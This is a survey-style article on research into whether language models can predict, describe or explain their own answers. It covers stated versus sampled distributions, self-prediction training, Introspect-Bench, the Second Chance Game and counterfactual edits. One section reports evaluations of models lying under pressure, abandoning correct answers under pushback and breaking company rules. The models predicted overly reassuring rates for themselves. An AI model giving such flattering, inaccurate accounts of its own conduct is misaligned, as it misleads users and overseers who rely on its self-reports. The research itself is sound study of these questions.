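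Jang and colleagues compared the proportions a model states with those it produces when sampled. They told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls it always chose A, but when asked to describe the distribution it wrote 70/30. Over five such tasks, its descriptions were on average 0.03 from the target. Its sampled answers were 0.43 to 0.52 away across eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including prompts that pointed out the bias or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Jang and colleagues call this a split between what a model knows and what it does. These tasks required little knowledge, though, since the prompt contained the target and the model had little more to do than repeat it.

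Their survey experiment was harder because GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions without being given the results. Asking once for the whole distribution gave a distance of 0.22 from the real survey, compared with 0.46 for pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents. In repeated calls, 57% of the simulated respondents tested gave the same answer to a question all 50 times. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found, on nine tasks, that distributions models wrote out were usually closer to human data than those built from repeated answers. Asking for a distribution therefore elicits knowledge that single answers do not show. That knowledge is about people, however, and repeated calls would better predict GPT-4o's next answer.

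Small models may be unable even to write out accurate probabilities for a distribution they can name. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on standard probability distributions. For five of six families, the model named the right type and parameters at least 90% of the time. But with Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities it wrote out were typically 0.71 from the target, as far off as its samples.

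Arabi and colleagues then trained the model to produce the spread. They drew 64 answers at a time and rewarded each answer x by 2(q(x) − p(x)), where q(x) is the requested probability of x and p(x) is the share of the other 63 answers that were x. If the target for heads is 30% and 80% of the other answers are heads, an answer of heads gets −1 and an answer of tails gets +1. About an hour of training on one graphics processor cut the error on five unfamiliar families from 0.589 to 0.376, after allowing for the error that even a perfect sampler would show. The remaining error is large, and here too training may have created the skill.

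In some settings, a model's stated probability is a better guide to the truth than the frequencies in its sampled answers. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities that models report with frequencies computed from ten sampled responses, and found that the sampled frequencies were more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano.

### Reading a forecast's spread from the activations

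In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried to predict a model's numerical answers from its activations, without questioning the model or sampling from it. They gave Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, a series of numbers to continue and used its activations at the last comma, before it had written any digits of the next number. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the size of a number is often settled only late in the writing.

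The probes were trained to predict the mean and median of 100 sampled continuations of each series, along with the greedy answer. Each probe is a small neural network with one part that predicts the order of magnitude and another that predicts the value within that scale. On about 66,000 artificial series, the probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On series between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the mean of the model's samples with an average squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for repeating its last value. The probe was less accurate for the greedy answer, with an error of 0.015.

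The probes estimated the spread by predicting seven quantiles, the values below which given shares of the samples fall. For the 75% quantile, the training penalty is three times as large when the prediction is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value with three quarters of the samples below it. The predicted gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles closely tracked the gap in the samples, and the probes' confidence intervals were well calibrated. Calibration was somewhat worse on kinds of data the probes had not seen in training.

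Before Llama writes a forecast, its activations therefore contain the information needed to predict its spread. It is harder to establish whether Llama has worked out that spread, because the activations also encode the input series, and a probe trained on thousands of examples might learn for itself that noisy series produce scattered forecasts. Three simple guesses are weak baselines for such a probe. As with other probes, the result is also not evidence that Llama could report the range in words.

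### Stated probabilities and the decisions that follow

The probability a model states can help predict its behaviour even if it isn't the frequency with which the model gives an answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment will score higher. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three asking how likely the event was and 13 asking for a decision.

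Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, has to account for all 16 answers. The log-odds of a yes decision are a + b × (the log-odds of z), so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. They estimated z from one group of answers, used it to predict the others, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 means ranking cases no better than chance and 1 means ranking them perfectly. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For the best of them, one plainly stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy that came from using all the other answers, but for weak models it gave much less.

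They also gave the same decision rule in three forms. An instruction to act above a 33% probability is equivalent to counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and to offering a bet that gains two points or loses one. Weaker models made different decisions depending on the form, and often bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to applying the same threshold in all three forms.

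This helps explain the step that Yang and Zhang found. If a strong model puts the chance of kidney disease at 40% and is instructed to test above 33%, it should recommend the test nearly every time. The 40% predicts the decision well, but it is not the share of conversations in which the model will recommend the test. Good prediction also doesn't require privileged access, since another capable model's estimate for the same patient might predict the decision nearly as well.

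The stated probability also varies between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five chains of thought about each of 30 cases in each area, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains of thought. A probability usually predicted a decision better when both followed the same reasoning. A user who wants to predict a model's decision will therefore usually get a better forecast by asking in the conversation where the reasoning took place, and can expect a somewhat different number in another conversation.

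### Common preferences hold steady and rare ones do not

A long list of stated probabilities might vary more than a single one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families write out the probability that a traveller with a given age and education would fly to each of 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times, mostly at a temperature of 0.2.

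The likeliest destinations were fairly consistent from one reply to the next. Huang and colleagues compared the top five in pairs of replies by dividing the number of destinations both lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.72, a little better than sharing four out of five, and 36 of 74 pairs had identical top fives. Below the top five, the replies differed more than twice as much. Part of that gap arises because small probabilities produce large relative differences. But the rarer destinations together held 37% to 40% of the probability, and new ones kept appearing. For flights from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 19 destinations in its first reply and 32 across twenty replies. The 8B version named 29 in its first reply and 100 across twenty. The pattern was the same for restaurants and household products.

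Each model's lists were stable, but they differed between models. The 70B and 405B versions of Llama put the same airport first for only 30% of the travellers, so the lists reflect the particular model as much as the travelling public. Like the lists that Wigler and Tsfasman collected, they may not match what the model answers when asked for a single choice. Huang and colleagues did not test this because they judged it infeasible at their scale to ask repeatedly for one destination and count the answers.

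## Predicting one's own choices

Huang and colleagues asked models what a traveller would do. A user can also ask a model what it would do itself, then check the prediction against its actual choice. This would be most useful where a model's answer after reasoning differs from its first reaction, because a quick forecast takes less computation than a long chain of thought.

### Forecasting a reasoned choice

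In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues introduce a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. One of them presents an ethical dilemma with two possible actions, A and B, and collects three distributions from the same model:

- **The choice after reasoning.** The prompt tells the model to think step by step, explain its reasoning, and then give its probabilities of taking A and B. The researchers average these over 10 runs.
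- **The immediate choice.** The model gives the two probabilities straight away and writes nothing else.
- **The prediction.** The prompt says that the model is about to reason through the dilemma step by step, tells it not to solve the dilemma yet, and asks what probabilities it will give afterwards. It also tells the model to focus on its own biases and tendencies. The model writes no reasoning, and the researchers again use 10 runs.

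Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth), a relationship, a setting and a complication. Naphade and colleagues then had three models judge each dilemma and kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed strongly. Disagreement between models doesn't ensure that any one model's own answers vary.

They compare the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and an estimate q, the divergence is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), summed over the possible answers x. It is zero when p and q match, and grows quickly when q gives a low probability to an answer that p makes likely.

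Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2 after reasoning. It had predicted 0.7 and 0.3, and its immediate choice was 0.4 and 0.6. The prediction is much closer to the final probabilities than the immediate choice is. The divergence for the prediction is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or 0.107 − 0.081, which is about 0.026. For the immediate choice it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or 0.555 − 0.220, which is about 0.335.

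| Invented example | Action A | Action B | Divergence from the choice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice after reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| Immediate choice | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.335 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.193 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, showed this pattern. On average, its predictions matched its choices after reasoning much more closely than its immediate choices did. Naphade and colleagues compared the predictions with choices made at several levels of reasoning effort. They call the results particularly striking "in certain large models", so the pattern may not hold for models generally. They conclude that a model has access to what it will decide after long reasoning before it starts to reason.

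The even split in the table beats the immediate choice even though it contains no information about the model. A prompt that only made a model less extreme could therefore lower the divergence on dilemmas where its first reaction was confident and wrong. Comparing the prediction with the immediate choice doesn't show whether the model foresaw its choices or only became more cautious.

The prediction prompt may also produce a better answer to the dilemma. It includes the full text and mentions careful reasoning, so the model may weigh the case more thoroughly before it writes its two numbers. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of attention in Qwen3-32B supports this reading. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. In one late layer, the prediction prompt spread attention more widely over the text than the direct prompt did. Transplanting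 the wider pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful and broad analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the prompt has improved the model's first reaction without requiring any self-knowledge.

The ground truth is also only an indirect measure of the model's choices, because the model states probabilities under all three prompts and never has to act. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o described a 70/30 split correctly but then chose A every time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.8 might likewise choose A in all ten conversations. Averaging also hides how much the stated probabilities vary between runs. An average of 0.8 could come from ten runs of 0.8, or from eight runs of 1 and two of 0, and only in the second case would a user see conflicting recommendations.

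### Whether another model could predict as well

A model might predict its own choices accurately by relying on general knowledge of how language models answer such questions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what privileged access would add. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your expression, your words or a medical measurement.

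It can be hard to tell whether a model knows its own settings or infers them from its output. In one experiment, a model could name its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like knowledge of an internal setting. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work showing that the model's report followed the style of the sentence, which any reader could judge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models.

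Researchers compare a model's predictions of its own answers with those of an outsider that has the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked hypothetical questions about a property of the model's answer, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and allowed no written reasoning. They then asked the underlying question in a separate conversation and checked the prediction.

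Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common property would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on each other's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, managed 31.8%. More data didn't close this gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

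Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions matched the spread of its answers. If a model asked for an animal says cat 60% of the time, bear 30% and bat 10%, the second letter of its answer will be "a" 70% of the time. They asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, both directly and as a hypothetical, and compared the frequencies. On one set of animal questions, Llama's average error was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after, compared with 21.3 for another model trained on Llama's behaviour. The training examples included only the most likely property, so Llama did not learn the spread from them.

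That is good evidence that the trained model's predictions vary along with its answers, but not that the model can describe the variation. In each run it named one letter, and the researchers got the 70% figure only by counting the runs. A user who asked once would see "a" or "e" and learn nothing about the other.

### The case for a simpler explanation

Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response would be if a user asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A trained model might ignore the hypothetical, complete the phrase with "Fuji" as usual, and answer "u". Llama would then beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers only because a model tends to give the same answer when someone rewords the question slightly. On this view, training taught the models to treat the hypothetical as a rewording of the direct question and taught them nothing about themselves.

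Binder and colleagues propose much the same mechanism, which they call self-simulation, but they count it as introspection. By their definition, a model introspects if it reports, by any method, a fact about itself that a stronger model with its training data can't report. They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. This rules out the idea that the model had memorised facts about itself. But the result is expected whether or not self-simulation counts as introspection, since a model that computes its current answer will follow any change in that answer.

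The two sides largely agree about what happens inside the model but disagree about what to call it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation meets the condition of privileged access. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own processing, such as the fact that it produced an answer by guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they work.

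The failures Binder and colleagues report fit the simulation account well. Trained models couldn't beat the simple guess when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. A person who dislikes violent films can predict that they would review one negatively without composing the review. The models seem to have had no similar general fact about themselves to draw on, and they couldn't silently compose a whole review to inspect it.

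The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama, trained on its own record, was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5%. Users who want to know how firm an answer is would care more about these predictions than about predictions of second letters.

### Controlling for similarity

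If Llama predicts its own choices better than GPT-4o does, the reason may be that the two models learned different things. Another model that closely resembled Llama might then predict Llama's choices as well as Llama does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and no extra training.

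One study used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The other method asks the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measures how strongly it favours each reply. If models have privileged access, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some of the OLMo models allowed this comparison because they had the same design but were trained from different random starting values.

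The replies matched the twin's probabilities about as well as they matched the model's own. Across all pairs of models, the match improved as the models became more alike, with no extra improvement when they were the same model. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. The models could do the tasks, since both methods produced accurate judgements of grammar, but the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

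Song and colleagues needed access to token probabilities, so they couldn't test most commercial models, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. They also measured sentence probabilities, which models never have to report in ordinary conversation. Still, their comparison is the stricter one, and it shows that outperforming a dissimilar model is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

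The same concern applies to Introspect-Bench, where Naphade and colleagues compared each model's score on itself with the scores of other models trying to predict it. The comparison covered the dilemmas and three other tasks: predicting a particular word of a reply, recognising which of several paraphrased prompts had produced a text, and guessing a secret word from clues the model had written earlier. On average, models scored higher on themselves than other models did (p = 0.021, so a gap at least that large would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real difference). The result is notable next to that of Binder and colleagues because these models hadn't received special training.

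The models came from several companies, and the comparison doesn't control for how similar they were. This is especially a problem for the clue-guessing task. If a model associates "grey" with elephants more than with battleships, its clues will work better for a second copy of itself than for a different model, without either copy having to predict anything. The task also barely distinguished the models, since every model scored above 90%.

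Later experiments with trained models gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal workings better than other models could, even more capable ones, and that a model did better the more it resembled the model it was explaining. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each other's behaviour and found that each did as well on the other's behaviour as the other model did itself. This fits the doubts that Zeng and colleagues had about their own training.

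### Asking about "AI agents in general"

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest test of this kind, on newer models. They used six small and mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, testing the last three both with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations covered behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking company rules. In one, a model answers exam questions and the user insists that a different option is correct. The researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject, and the model has to predict those rates.

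The researchers scored predicted rates by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. They also asked other models the same question, and asked each model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself.

| What the predictor received | Who predicted, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
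| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record on other cases | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record on other cases | An outside model, about this model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
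| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (a simple average) | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when given more information. But even when shown the exact questions, they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their predictions also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). On some tests, such as which school subjects a model finds hard, the models behaved so similarly that there was almost nothing specific to each model to predict. On tests of rule-breaking by agents, the models differed a great deal, but asking them about themselves still gave no consistent advantage.

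On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation consistently estimated a lower rate for themselves than for a generic agent, by 0.15. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time, and predicted the same for AI assistants in general. A user who asks "Would you change your mind if I pushed?" will therefore tend to get too reassuring an answer.

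The three strongest models predicted their own behavior no better than the smaller ones, though the margin of error was wide enough to hide a small gain. After the researchers controlled for how other models behave, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behavior (a partial correlation of 0.12), but this could reflect close reading of the questions.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their result differs from that of Binder and colleagues because a model can compute the second letter of an answer in the same pass that would produce the answer, but no single pass computes how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations, so the model has no such value to read off. This hypothesis matches the failure on film reviews. Predicting the frequency of each possible answer falls between these cases. The probabilities of a one-word answer exist when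 the model is about to write it, while the variation among long recommendations emerges only over many runs.

### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

All these experiments depend on what a model says about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead uses the Second Chance Game, which a model can win only by acting on a prediction of its own answer. The model first answers a set of questions. Later it sees one of them again, with its earlier answer blanked out and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message may be false, but to comply, the model has to work out what it said before and pick something else.

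Any change to a prompt changes some answers, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which tells the model its response was lost in transmission and asks it to choose again. The score is the extra share of answers that change in the game, divided by the largest possible extra share. If a model changes 10% of its answers after the neutral message and 40% in the game, it scores 30/90, or 0.33. A model that always identified its earlier answer would score 1.

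Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on graduate-level science questions and obscure facts. Many scored significantly above zero, and newer and larger models tended to do better. But even the best models changed their answers only half as often as they should have.

A model could also change its answers without knowing what it had said, by picking at random, choosing an option it considers implausible, or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for these strategies in the 12 models that report token probabilities. Random picking would give chance accuracy on questions the model had previously got wrong, and nearly all the models did better than that. A model avoiding its first choice should usually move to its second. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, the four models it examined moved to their second choice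 in 43.5% to 73.1% of changed answers, compared with 33% expected from picking at random among the other three options. Erratic behaviour would spread the model's probabilities more evenly over the options, and several models showed this. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

The preference for the second choice suggests that how a model ranks its alternatives affects what it does even when nobody asks for a list. But the game doesn't test for privileged access, because it compares each model only with itself under a neutral message. Another capable model might guess equally well which option GPT-4o had picked. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, which suggests that some of the changes came from answers that were already unstable. If the models had remembered or reconstructed their earlier answers, the confident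 ones would have been the easiest to avoid.

Grok 3 did better at naming its answer than at avoiding it. In another of Ackerman's games, where a model can hand a question to a teammate, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given. On factual questions, this often matched its earlier answer, especially when that answer had been more probable. Yet on the same questions in the Second Chance Game, it didn't change its answers any more often than after the neutral message. A model can state its answer just by answering the question, but to avoid that answer it has to use the information for something else.

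### Octopuses, crows and the wrong conversation

Users are most likely to ask a model to predict its own answers in the middle of a chat, after it has already given one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested this situation in December 2025 and described the test in a post on his blog, The Splintered Mind, titled *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*. He first asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name their favourite animal, ten times each in new chats. They chose the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini chose the dolphin in the other three.

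He then opened 12 new chats and first asked for the model's second-favourite animal. The answer was the octopus in 11 of them, although the model nearly always names the octopus as its favourite when that is the first question. When he next asked for the favourite, the answer was crows, ravens or the crow family in 8 of the 12 chats.

In ten of these chats, the model had named the octopus as its second favourite and some other animal as its favourite. Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had first asked for its favourite. Every reply was no or probably not. He then asked what percentage of the time it would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok's and ChatGPT's estimates were 0% or close to it, Claude's ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini's were 0% and 30%. In the first round, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude had named the octopus as their favourite 100% of the time, and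 Gemini had done so 70% of the time.

Ten chats per model is a small sample, and ten octopuses out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. But if Claude's true rate were 25%, the chance of ten octopuses in a row would be about one in a million. *AI loves octopuses*, an earlier test of 22 models with 113 requests each, found a less universal preference, with the octopus in 37% of answers, the dolphin in 24% and the dog in 12%. Schwitzgebel suspects that the choice of models, the exact prompt or traces of his past use could explain the difference. With ice cream, ChatGPT and Grok made the same mistake about mint chocolate chip, while Claude and Gemini were less consistent about their favourite flavour.

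One defence of the models is that "you" refers to the character in the current conversation. Perhaps the opening question about second place created a speaker who really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that, to be accurate, the model should then have said that asking the other question first would have created a different speaker, who likes octopuses best. A reader, John Baez, reported in the comments that Claude Opus 4.5 came closer to such an answer. After ranking crows above octopuses, it volunteered that it had constructed the ranking during the conversation rather than drawn it from a stable preference.

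The mistake probably arose because, by the time Schwitzgebel asked for a percentage, the input included the model's own statement that crows came first, and "0%" is consistent with that statement. Smolin and Wilder found that a stated probability predicts a decision better when both follow the same reasoning. Here the model made its prediction after one conversation but was predicting its answer in another, so the context that the prediction shared with the crow answer misled it. The experiment didn't include new chats in which the percentage question came first, so it can't show whether the models would have estimated their octopus rate better without the crow answer in the input.

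## Writing the change that would alter the answer

An accurate forecast of a model's answer doesn't tell a user what would change it, but the user can ask the model to rewrite the input in a way it predicts would have changed its answer. This rewrite is called a *counterfactual self-explanation*. To write one, the model has to find an edit as well as predict its effect.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would change the prediction to low risk, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would. The doctor learns from this which fact mattered and roughly how much. Anyone can check the reply by giving the same model the altered patient details in a new conversation.

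### Finding the smallest edit that works

A reply can pass that check and still mislead. If a pressure of 130 would also have changed the prediction, the doctor will think the patient's pressure has to change much more than it does. To notice this, an experimenter has to know the smallest edit that would work. Nobody can find that edit in ordinary text, because there are too many ways to rewrite a paragraph. Mayne and colleagues used inputs so small that they could test the model on every possible one.

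They built three datasets. For income, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible people. For house prices, it predicts from the area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether the price exceeds $1.5 million (1,600 houses). For heart disease, it uses age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients). The model's answers to a whole dataset show its decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. These answers are the ground truth for the model's behaviour, whether or not they are correct.

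After each answer, the model had to revise the data so that it would have given the opposite answer. In one version of the experiment, it could make any edit. In the other, it was told to make the smallest change necessary, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The researchers then looked up the answer the model had already given to the revised data in a separate conversation.

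They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance, which the second prompt explained to the model. For inputs a and b with p facts each, it is

d(a, b) = (1/p) Σ |aₖ − bₖ| / rangeₖ

The measure is the change in each fact divided by that fact's full range in the data, averaged over the facts. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every fact moves from one end of its range to the other.

Suppose a model prices a house of 3,000 square feet, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, below $1.5 million. The nearest house it prices above that has 4,000 square feet and is otherwise identical. Areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance between the two houses is 1,000/9,500 averaged over the four features, or 0.026. If the model proposes 3,500 square feet, its answer stays the same and the edit is invalid. If it proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000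 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, its answer changes, but the distance is 0.643.

*Validity* is the share of edits that flip the answer. *Excess distance* is how much further a valid edit goes than the smallest valid edit. For the largest house, it is 0.643 − 0.026, or about 0.62. *Exact match* is the share of all edits that are valid and as small as a valid edit can be.

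### Too far or not far enough

The table averages results from seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models (built on Qwen 32B and Llama 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Data | Request | Validity | Excess distance of valid edits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
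| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 0.36 | Below 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the models were free to make any edit, their edits nearly always flipped their answers but were much larger than necessary. When they had to make the smallest edit that would work, their edits were usually too small to flip the answer. On the income data, the share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all three datasets, the share that exactly matched the smallest sufficient edit rose only from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

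An edit can be valid and nearly useless, as the house-price task shows. When o3 had to change an answer from "below $1.5 million" to "above", it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. All its unrestricted edits to houses flipped the answer, but none was the smallest that would have worked, and the average excess distance was 0.42. Proposing the largest house requires no knowledge of where the boundary lies, because a model that prices any house above $1.5 million will almost certainly price the largest one above it too, so the user learns only that bigger houses cost more.

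When o3 had to make the smallest edit, 40% of its edits to houses were valid, the best result of the seven models on that set. The valid edits overshot by only 0.015 on average, but this figure overstates the model's ability. Mayne and colleagues explain that the models tended to make tiny edits, which flip the answer only if the original input was already close to the boundary. In that case a tiny edit is also likely to be the smallest possible, and more than half of the valid edits in this version of the experiment matched the smallest possible edit exactly. A fixed rule that always changed one fact by one step in the sensible direction would also find some exact matches. They don't report how such a rule would score, so it is unclear how much of the 14.9% reflects knowledge of the boundary.

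The pattern persisted at a temperature of 1. It also persisted under three other measures of distance and when the researchers reworded each request in 20 ways, although they ran these two checks only on Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models did not do consistently better, and neither did models that reason before answering.

### Three possible causes

A model might fail because its answers near the boundary vary between runs, so that no particular edit is reliably the smallest. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and gave them all to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1. Llama's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 versions. So most of the invalid edits missed by more than the boundary moves.

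Another possibility is that the models can't measure distance. The researchers asked each model 1,000 times which of four houses was closest to a given house. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The four models that don't reason before answering scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have held them back. But the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and 100%, and o3 scored 100%, and they still got most of their smallest edits wrong.

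That leaves the possibility that a model cannot predict its own answer to an input it hasn't seen. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B edited descriptions of houses. The model reasoned about what generally makes houses expensive and often wrote about another model's decision boundary. It never reasoned about whether its own answer would change.

They then gave it a six-step plan. The model had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the revised data in a new conversation, predict its answer, adjust the edit accordingly, repeat this for at least five candidates and choose the smallest that worked. It followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits went slightly further past the boundary than before. In one published example, the house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model decided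 to cut the area to 9,500 square feet, reasoning that its "internal model" would then probably put the price below $1.5 million.

Prompting got the model to try to predict its own behavior, but the predictions didn't help. Mayne and colleagues noticed that many were wrong, though they did not measure how many, and they tried this on only one model. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded this, self-modelling improved.

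A model can also put the boundary in the wrong place when it explains its general rule. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares the boundary implied by the model's explanation with the pattern in the data on 20 prediction tasks. In six tasks, both the predictions and the explanation matched the pattern, and in ten, neither did. In the other four, the predictions largely followed the pattern, but the explanation gave a plausible rule with a different boundary.

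Feedback can make up for some of what the model doesn't know about itself. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had models revise their edits repeatedly, using feedback that included the model's confidence. This gave a better balance between flipping the answer and keeping the edit small than three existing methods. A user can do something similar by trying a proposed edit in a new conversation and reporting the result to the model.

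### Why larger models did better on text

Results on ordinary text look much better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and, in a second task, decided whether one sentence follows from another. After classifying a text, the model had to edit it as little as possible to change the classification, then classify the edited text from scratch.

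The share of edits that flipped the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, Llama's share rose from 4% at the smallest size to 89% at the largest, averaged over three ways of asking. With the simplest request, Qwen 72B's edits flipped its answer 94% of the time on both tasks.

The two studies cover different ranges of size, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that ability made no difference. Much of the gain came from models smaller than 27 billion parameters, the smallest size that Mayne and colleagues tested. The flip rate didn't rise on either task between Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B. Llama did no better on film reviews at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, though it still improved on the sentence task. Models that already flip more than nine answers in ten also have no room to gain another 12 points per doubling.

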